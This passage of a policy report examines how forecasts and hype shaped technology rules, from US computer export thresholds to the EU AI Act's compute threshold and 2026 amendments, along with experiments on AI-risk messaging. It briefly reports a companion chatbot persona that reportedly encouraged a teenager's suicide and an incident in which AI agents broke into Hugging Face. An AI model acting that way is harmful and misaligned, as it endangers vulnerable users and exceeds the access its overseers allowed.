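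| August 2000 | 45,000 | Tier 2 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, after tiers 1 and 2 merged |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

Between February 1994 and January 2002 the main threshold rose about 127-fold, which means it doubled roughly every 14 months.

The Bureau of Export Administration's 1996 rule, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, made an unusually clear forecast that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available on world markets within two years. The bureau wanted a policy that would last 18 to 24 months, the interval at which it had planned since 1993 to review the controls.

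The forecast came from a Stanford University study, which found that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control. In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, said the study offered no empirical evidence for this finding. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level deemed uncontrollable in their own study. The GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, so officials may have relaxed the controls too early.

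The new thresholds cut export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a customer in Russia or China was civilian. An IBM subsidiary sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, and later paid an $8.5 million fine.

Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that made the controls harder to relax. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The president could raise that level, but had to justify the change to Congress and then wait six months. The licensing thresholds next rose in August 1999, three and a half years after the 1996 rule, although the bureau had planned to review them within two years. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip alone reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, which exceeded the level the government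 had treated in 1996 as too powerful for a Chinese military buyer.

### How linked computers got round the thresholds

Officials had expected chips to get faster, even if they misjudged the pace. Clustering, in which many ordinary computers share a network and each works on part of the same task, was a more serious problem for the rule. Every machine in a cluster could be legal to export without a licence, yet 18 machines of 4,000 MTOPS would together reach 72,000 MTOPS if their speeds simply added up. A real cluster loses some of that speed because its machines must wait for each other.

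GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 threshold that President Clinton had just announced. One cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. The GAO called the controls ineffective. Government experts and company representatives also told the GAO that MTOPS was an outdated measure, because it depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and largely ignored how fast a machine could fetch data from memory. Commerce's advisers had examined three alternatives, but none solved the problem of clusters.

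Clinton set the new threshold at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001. His reports to Congress didn't mention that clusters had passed that level, and they considered only 22 of the 172 military uses that an earlier study had identified at or below it. The threshold was now based on a forecast of what companies would soon be selling, much more than on what a foreign army could do with the machines.

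The controls probably had some value, since a licence requirement could make some military work slower and more expensive even if it couldn't prevent it. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software their staff had to do much of the work by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single powerful machine.

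The next forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised the tier 3 threshold to 190,000 MTOPS after a letter from a coalition of computer companies. His administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. GAO checked with the ten companies listed as makers of these servers and found that only one was producing them (*Export Controls*, 2002). Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally.

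Demand for faster relief was also weaker than the companies suggested. Commerce had received only 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and had approved 15. Computers at or below the new threshold could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's computing needs. The rule had lagged behind the market but now ran ahead of it, and this time the error came from a promissory expectation.

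In January 2001, Clinton said that he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful measure was available, but that the 1997 law required him to keep them. In 2002, the Commerce Department said that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

The government nevertheless replaced the measure in April 2006, after an international agreement and a report to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) admitted that MTOPS could overstate the scientific power of cheap computers by up to a factor of two. The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. It multiplies this rate by 0.9 for vector computers (specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole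 list of numbers) and by 0.3 for others.

The licensing threshold under this formula was 0.75. A vector machine that performs one trillion operations per second scores 0.9 and needs a licence. An ordinary machine of the same speed scores 0.3 and would need one only if it reached 2.5 trillion. This shifted the controls towards the computers that officials thought mattered most for national security, but it meant accepting that they could no longer control clusters of ordinary ones.

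### Who could change the rule, and who wanted to

These five policies can suggest explanations, but they can't show how often rules survive a wrong forecast. Three of them arguably adapted reasonably well: the guidelines on gene splicing, the German programme and the export controls. Even in a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. This sample isn't random, because people remember these policies for forecasts that went wrong and more easily miss rules that quietly expired or needed no change.

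| Policy | Who could revise it | Review built into the policy | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene-splicing guidelines | NIH | Continuing review by an advisory committee | NIH relaxed them from 1978 |
| Supersonic ban | FAA | None | FAA proposed a replacement in 2026 |
| Cellulosic mandate | EPA for yearly amounts, Congress for targets | Yearly estimate of production | Targets stayed and EPA waived most of each one |
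| German fuel-cell support | Federal government, with industry | Ten-year programme | Support continued beside new support for batteries |
| Computer export controls | President, within limits set by Congress | Planned every 18 to 24 months | Presidents raised the thresholds and replaced the measure |

An agency's power to revise a rule helps, but it isn't enough. The FAA could have replaced the supersonic ban's speed limit at any time after engineers learned to measure and predict booms well. Requiring a review isn't enough either, because the review can miss the important question. The EPA had to review the cellulosic mandate every year, but it considered only how much fuel companies would make, not whether a target of 16 billion gallons still made sense. Similarly, the reports to Congress on computer exports left out clusters.

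It also matters whether a rule lets people collect the evidence that could change it. Biologists continued to experiment under the NIH guidelines, and some of their experiments tested the danger the guidelines were meant to prevent. The supersonic ban allowed test flights, but it removed most of the commercial reason to design an aircraft worth testing, so it discouraged companies from producing the evidence the FAA was waiting for.

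The interests of the people affected explain much of the rest. Biologists wanted looser guidelines and could support their case with experiments. Computer companies lost sales whenever a threshold fell behind the market, so they pressed for increases, and by 2002 the government was accepting their forecasts without much checking. Corn growers had a reason to protect the biofuel law even though its cellulosic targets had not been met. A new rule on supersonic flight would have most helped the makers and passengers of aircraft that did not exist, and for decades few of them could ask for one.

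## Expectations in AI strategy papers and in the drafting of the EU AI Act

Governments began to publish national AI strategies in 2017, several years before most of them wrote binding rules for AI. These papers usually set out what a government expects of the technology and what it intends to spend on it. Legislators adopted the European Union's AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Its successive versions show which rules they added or postponed as expectations of AI changed.

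### What the strategy papers promised

*National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025) compares civilian AI strategies and military position papers from the United States, China, France and Germany. Bareis did the civilian comparison with Christian Katzenbach, and they also published it as a journal article, *Talking AI into Being* (2022).

Bareis and Katzenbach found that the four governments told nearly the same story. AI was inevitable, it would upend society, and other countries were already competing for it, so the nation needed strong leadership. But they promised different futures. China's government expected AI to help it manage society, for example, while President Emmanuel Macron of France promised AI that would serve humanity.

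The governments also pledged money, about €1.5 billion in France and about €3 billion in Germany. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such spending helps create the future a strategy describes and makes other futures harder to choose. This resembles van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, except that the government is one of the promoters. Bareis calls policymakers both "victims and perpetrators" of AI hype.

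These findings depend on how the scholars interpreted passages about national greatness or foreign rivals. Governments also write strategies to announce ambitions, so bold promises are unsurprising. And a story that all four governments told can't explain why they later regulated AI so differently. France and Germany came under the AI Act, China issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms and chatbots, and the US Congress had still not passed a general AI law by December 2026.

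The military papers show more directly how an expectation can affect a rule. Governments have spent years in Geneva discussing limits on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention. In 2018 Germany proposed a definition that required such a weapon to have the ability to "develop self-awareness". No existing weapon is self-aware, so a ban that used this definition would not have covered any of them. The delegations could not agree on whether autonomous weapons already existed, and Russia's delegation complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". Bareis attributes the confusion partly to officials' poor understanding of AI and partly to national interests. A government that wants to keep developing these weapons benefits from a definition that excludes them.

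Interviews can reveal expectations that people leave out of official papers. For *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom. Their comments cover 2017 to 2019, an uncertain period before long-term investment and regulation took shape in 2020 and 2021. He also studied documents from earlier periods of excitement about AI, from 1960 to 1975 and from 1980 to 1990. He concluded that hype tends to move between social groups instead of fading, for instance when people outside the field take it up or specialists rename their techniques.

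If Galanos is right, officials have another reason to distrust Gartner's hype cycle. Engineers may already have lowered their expectations by the time ministers raise theirs, so no single curve would describe both groups. But his interviewees all worked on developing AI, so their accounts are more reliable about their own field than about what ministers believed.

Public consultations don't necessarily correct for hype. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey drew on their experience of contributing to AI policy in the United Kingdom and Canada, and found that hype and a sense of inevitability were among the dominant messages. Two participants' experience is limited evidence, but it fits what Joly found about earlier technologies.

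### How a board game became a race

Much of the talk of an AI race goes back to the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. More than 200 million people watched. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many for a computer to search, and experts had not expected a machine to master it soon. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. Chinese authorities banned live coverage of the match.

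Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Boine recounts that the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into expanding its space programme.

American writers and officials took up the comparison. In October 2018 Wired published an article titled "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". In March 2021 a national security commission set up by Congress reported that the Go victory had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. The commission also recommended large federal investment in chip factories, and Congress provided $52 billion in subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

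Boine argues that the Cold War story made export controls and limits on investment seem natural, and made cooperation on AI safety seem naive. The story may also have helped cause the race it described. A Chinese official who read that Washington was considering a 5G network without China had good reason to want China to make more of its own technology.

The evidence supports only part of this account. A national plan of that size probably took more than two months to write, so the match against Ke Jie is unlikely to have prompted it, though the earlier match against Lee Sedol could have. Boine points out that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States, which suggests that Americans projected a rivalry onto it. But the plan did call AI a new focus of international competition.

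The chip subsidies had other causes. Carmakers and other manufacturers ran short of chips in 2020 and 2021, and most advanced chips came from a single company in Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China. Congress might well have paid for new factories even if expectations about AI had been lower.

### A law modelled on scandals

The drafting of the AI Act began with harms that had already happened. From about 2016, journalists and researchers reported many cases of software that treated people unfairly. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that a program used by American courts wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. With the help of an algorithm, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, and many fell into debt when they had to repay their childcare allowances.

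Boine argues that officials had these cases in mind when the European Commission prepared its 2020 white paper on AI and its 2021 proposed law. To them, AI mostly meant software that sorts, scores or recognises people. The proposal therefore regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and classed others as high-risk, including AI for hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and migration. Companies would have to meet safety requirements before selling a high-risk system, much as they do for lifts or medical devices.

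Good evidence supported this part of the Act at the time, because people had already suffered the harms it was meant to prevent. But a list based on scandals depends on what journalists and researchers happen to have investigated. It also relies on each system having a recognisable use, which was true of a program for screening résumés but not of a chatbot that can write a poem or debug software.

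### ChatGPT and the compute threshold

The Commission's proposal for the Act had no category for general-purpose AI. But Slovenia suggested an article on general-purpose systems in November 2021, while it held the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The Act was still under negotiation when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The release made it urgent to decide how to regulate general-purpose AI, when there was still little evidence of the harm products like ChatGPT might do.

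According to Boine, the people best prepared to advise on general-purpose models were researchers and campaigners worried about AI that could match human abilities and might threaten humanity's survival. They had followed companies such as OpenAI for years. Many shared the companies' belief that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and they proposed using the amount of computing power a model used to decide whether it needed extra safety measures.

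The belief rested on *scaling laws*, which OpenAI researchers described in January 2020. They found that a language model's performance improves predictably with the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), the amount of training data and the amount of computation. In their results, ten times more computation reduced a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 11%.

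The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word fragments would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the number of parameters would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer would then have to assess the model's risks, test it against attacks, secure it and report serious incidents.

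The case for this threshold has three steps, and the evidence for them was uneven. Researchers had measured how loss changes with computation over a wide range. Useful abilities followed loss less regularly, because a small improvement in prediction can make a large difference to one task and none to another. The link between ability and danger was weaker still, since danger also depends on who uses a model and what safeguards it has.

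Boine notes that some serious researchers doubted that more computation would be enough to produce human-level AI. But the Act's compute threshold required only that the models trained with the most computation in 2023 were generally the most capable, a reasonable assumption at the time. It was harder to say whether the assumption would remain reasonable, and the Act lets the Commission change the threshold.

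Boine does not cite meeting records or interviews to show that these advisers persuaded the negotiators. Optimistic expectations also influenced the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the underlying models should mostly regulate themselves, partly because they hoped that European companies would become serious competitors. The deal reached the following month put light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on those above the threshold. The threshold also helped the negotiators compromise, because it spared smaller developers the heavier duties.

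### A harm that both sets of rules may miss

Boine gives companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner, as an example of what the Act may miss. A 14-year-old boy took his own life after forming a romantic attachment to a persona on Character.AI. According to Boine, the persona had encouraged him to do it.

The danger of such a chatbot comes from how it behaves towards a lonely or suicidal user, not from how much computation was used to train it. Boine expects training such models to take far fewer than 10^25 operations, and perhaps fewer than 10^23, the level at which the Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include friendship either.

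The law partly covers companion chatbots. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists a duty to tell users they are dealing with AI, and a ban on systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The duty to inform may do little for a teenager who already knows his companion is software. The ban could do more, but a regulator would have to prove, after the harm has occurred, that a chatbot meets the ban's conditions. The high-risk rules, by contrast, require a company to look for problems before it sells a product.

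Boine suggests that nobody drafting the Act anticipated this harm, but there had been a warning. In February 2023, ten months before negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose models, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risks to children. The gap in the Act would be evidence of crowding out if negotiators had dropped a proposal covering companion chatbots to make time for catastrophic risks, but nothing in Boine's account shows that they did.

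### Human reasoning by "next year"

By 2025 European leaders were also making hopeful forecasts about advanced AI. In a budget speech that May, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen recalled that officials negotiating the current EU budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year", she said, as quoted in *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission likewise expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence".

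On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that the signatories complained she had relied on technology executives' marketing instead of scientific evidence. According to CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they also warned that repeating such claims could distort EU policy. The letter pointed to harms people already faced, including discrimination and loss of privacy.

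The forecast has proved more accurate than the letter's signatories expected, since AI systems did begin to do real research in 2026. But the signatories objected to the grounds for the forecast. A company that raises money by promising human-level AI is a poor choice as the only source for a public forecast, even if the forecast comes true. The Commission could have answered the letter by publishing test results and a range of expert estimates.

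The speech's effect on policy is harder to establish. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) gives several examples of what speculation costs. The Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on its own generative AI project, which relies on cloud contracts that cost nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. Those contracts came before the speech, and €7 million is a small part of the EU's budget. The stronger example is the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, so a mistaken forecast of demand could be expensive. But demand for data centres can grow a great deal even if AI never reasons like a person.

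### What changed in 2026

Nine days after the letter, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the AI Act (European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025)). It proposed to delay the high-risk rules until the technical standards that companies needed were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council kept those two dates but no longer tied the start of the rules to the standards. The rules will therefore start on those dates even if the standards are ready early or are late again, unless legislators change the law once more.

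Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Rule | Earlier date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
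| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments for new AI ("sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking by AI generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
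| Ban on "nudification" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Some requirements also became lighter. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not count as high-risk on that basis. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Machinery makers no longer fall directly under the Act, although the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate law on machinery.

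In the middle of an effort to reduce burdens on business, legislators took up a present harm and agreed within months to ban nudification tools, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. As with the cases behind the 2021 proposal, a scandal with identifiable victims gave legislators something specific to prohibit.

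### Did hype loosen the Act?

Ruschemeier (2026) argues in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* that hype clearly influenced the Omnibus. She describes an "innovation narrative" in which AI means innovation, innovation is desirable without limit, and regulation gets in its way. Talk of a race adds pressure to act quickly, although AI development has no finish line.

She also thinks that large technology companies have gained influence through what she calls "epistemic capture". These companies publish a great deal of research on AI, including its ethics, and few universities can afford to study the largest models independently. Lawmakers therefore depend on the companies for much of the knowledge needed to regulate them.

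Her best example is the Commission's proposal to let developers use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to develop and operate AI. Ruschemeier points out that a system for making deepfakes could benefit from this exception, while a conventional algorithm for life-saving medical research could not. That difference is hard to justify except by a belief that AI deserves special treatment. But the exception was part of a separate bill in the same package, and the AI regulation adopted in 2026 does not contain it. That regulation allows some additional use of sensitive data, only where strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias.

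A simpler explanation for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act sets broad requirements, such as suitable data and human oversight, and the standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

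Parliament and the Council gave these delays, along with late preparations by national authorities, as a reason for the amendments. They wrote that together these had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". The failed forecast was therefore partly about administration rather than AI's capabilities, since legislators had assumed in 2024 that the standards and the authorities would be ready within two years.

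Legislators could still have kept the original date, because companies may comply with the Act without using the standards. Many firms would have had to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what the requirements meant, and some might have guessed wrong. Postponing the date saved them that cost but left job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

Concern about competitiveness helps explain why legislators chose to spare the companies. Reports on the European economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi led EU leaders to call for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commission has since proposed ten packages to simplify EU laws, on subjects that include farming, chemicals and defence. Hype about AI can't explain looser rules on chemicals. But the two explanations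 overlap, because officials who expect AI to bring rapid growth will also expect a large economic loss from slowing AI down.

Ruschemeier accepts that geopolitical tensions, economic trends and new political majorities contributed. Raposo (2026) criticizes the Omnibus from the opposite side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the Omnibus hardly loosened it.

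The obligations on developers of advanced models stayed on schedule, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. This suggests that excitement about advanced AI was not the main cause, since these developers might otherwise have gained the most. Xinhua reported that developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control.

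The rules inspired by fear of powerful AI went ahead while the rules against discrimination had to wait. Practical differences could explain this, though a critic could see it as crowding out. Only a few companies make the largest models, their obligations had already applied for a year, and the Commission had given them a code of practice to use in place of standards. The delayed high-risk rules affect far more businesses. In California, too, the bill against the better-documented harm was the more expensive one to comply with.

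Official texts show which expectations people voiced, but they seldom show whether those expectations produced the rule, and they can't settle how much each cause mattered. The opening paragraphs of an EU regulation give reasons that Parliament and the Council were both willing to state publicly, and they are unlikely to mention pressure from lobbyists. The 10^25 threshold is easier to trace to an expectation, because legislators would hardly have chosen it unless they thought computation mattered. A postponed deadline could have many causes, and a researcher would need dated drafts, records of meetings with lobbyists and interviews with the negotiators to separate them.

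### What newspapers wrote before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found little AI hype in three leading American newspapers, although critics often assume that the press spreads it. They studied 208 articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three trained graduate students recorded whether each article emphasised benefits or costs, whom it quoted, and whether it used the language of hype or of disappointment.

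Most articles expressed neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment was the more common of the two. About 90% focused on the present. More than half mentioned limits to what AI could do, while only five mentioned mass job losses and a few mentioned a threat to human existence. Terms such as "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and then usually in criticism of exaggerated claims.

Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. This lead came mostly from The Wall Street Journal, which published 100 of the articles and was the most positive of the three newspapers. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% and 40%.

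These results make it less likely that newspapers were the source of any hype that reached policymakers that year. European officials were then working on the first version of the AI Act, though they presumably relied more on European newspapers and their own advisers. The study also ends five months before the release of ChatGPT, after which coverage of AI rose sharply, so it can't show how the press covered AI when the Commission wrote the Omnibus.

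An article's tone was closely related to whom the journalist quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% emphasised its benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake or nobody at all. Some of this difference probably reflects the subject, since a report on a product launch is likely to quote the company and to be favourable anyway. Drawbacks still dominated in 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, usually because the journalists added their own criticism.

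## Experiments on whether talk of catastrophe displaces present concerns

Researchers can test how news coverage affects readers by giving different articles to groups chosen at random and then asking everyone the same questions. Counting what newspapers print can't show these effects. Several teams have run such experiments on claims about AI, mostly with ordinary citizens. The closest experiment on legislators did not test warnings of catastrophe.

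### Three experiments with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the "distraction hypothesis" that warnings about human extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

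In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would all have the same tone.

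Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they also calculated results that correct for this.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Significant after correction |
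| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
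| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. If anything, they may have made participants more worried about those harms too. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

One result suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051). A biased hiring tool may simply look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The third study did not find the same effect. Its estimate was +0.11, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. This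 study deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one picked at random from each category.

These results make it hard to argue that a few alarming headlines push present harms out of people's minds, but they are less informative about the effect of years of alarming coverage. The control group had lived through the same public debate as the other participants, so the experiments measured only the effect of five more headlines, minutes after people read them. Hoes cautiously concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

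Longer exposure can have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no control group. The survey also measured only views on existential risk, so it can't show whether attendees became less worried about anything else.

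### Which warnings make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The themes were jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

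Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take extinction seriously and want the public to demand rules that would help prevent it. Their paper first argues on psychological grounds that talk of extinction puts people off, then presents the test that confirmed this.

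The method can rank messages but can't show whether any of them works, because people have to choose a best and a worst even if none of the four appeals to them. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but the theme ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

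A British trial also found that extinction was the weakest theme. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index out of 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. This research was also meant to help campaigners. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group promised "strategic intelligence for AI safety campaigns".

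The issues that frighten people may differ from those that make them act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports Social Change Lab's finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

If extinction is such a weak message with the public, it seems less likely to crowd out people's other worries. It can still persuade politicians, however. According to the same forum post, the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

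### What promises do to support for regulation

Most of these studies test warnings. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also tested promises, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

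| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The optimistic statement therefore reduced demand for intervention, as critics of hype would expect, but the warning's effect was about two and a half times as large. The optimistic statement changed the minds only of people who had been pessimistic beforehand. Battiston and colleagues found no remaining difference between the groups in a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants a couple of months later.

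The optimistic politician also promised to promote AI and the pessimistic one to protect workers, so participants may have been reacting to these promises as well as to the forecasts. The effects on support for specific policies were less clear. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for tighter rules on large technology companies, but these effects were close to the smallest the study could detect.

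Forecasts can also leave people's policy views unchanged. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the earlier dates did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs, and UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests this may be because that date seemed more credible. In three earlier experiments by Zhang, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), warnings about automation also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it.

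These results are compatible with those of Battiston and colleagues. People who hear that AI threatens jobs may agree that politicians should do something without changing their minds about what. Many people already favour regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, in which people generally put safety before innovation.

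Events may persuade people more than forecasts do. The messaging firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. The July script backed up warnings of catastrophe with quotes from the heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. The August script described the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face instead, and the warnings became much more believable, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

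Engagious also found that participants backed six specific measures, such as compulsory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Participants did not believe many claims in an optimistic script about health, food and the economy. The firm worked with small groups and changed the script between rounds instead of assigning scripts at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

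A better test of promises may come from *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered in June 2026. It compares how two videos affect support for regulating AI among 1,500 people. One video is about technology replacing workers, and the other is about technology making them more productive.

### An experiment on 7,300 state legislators

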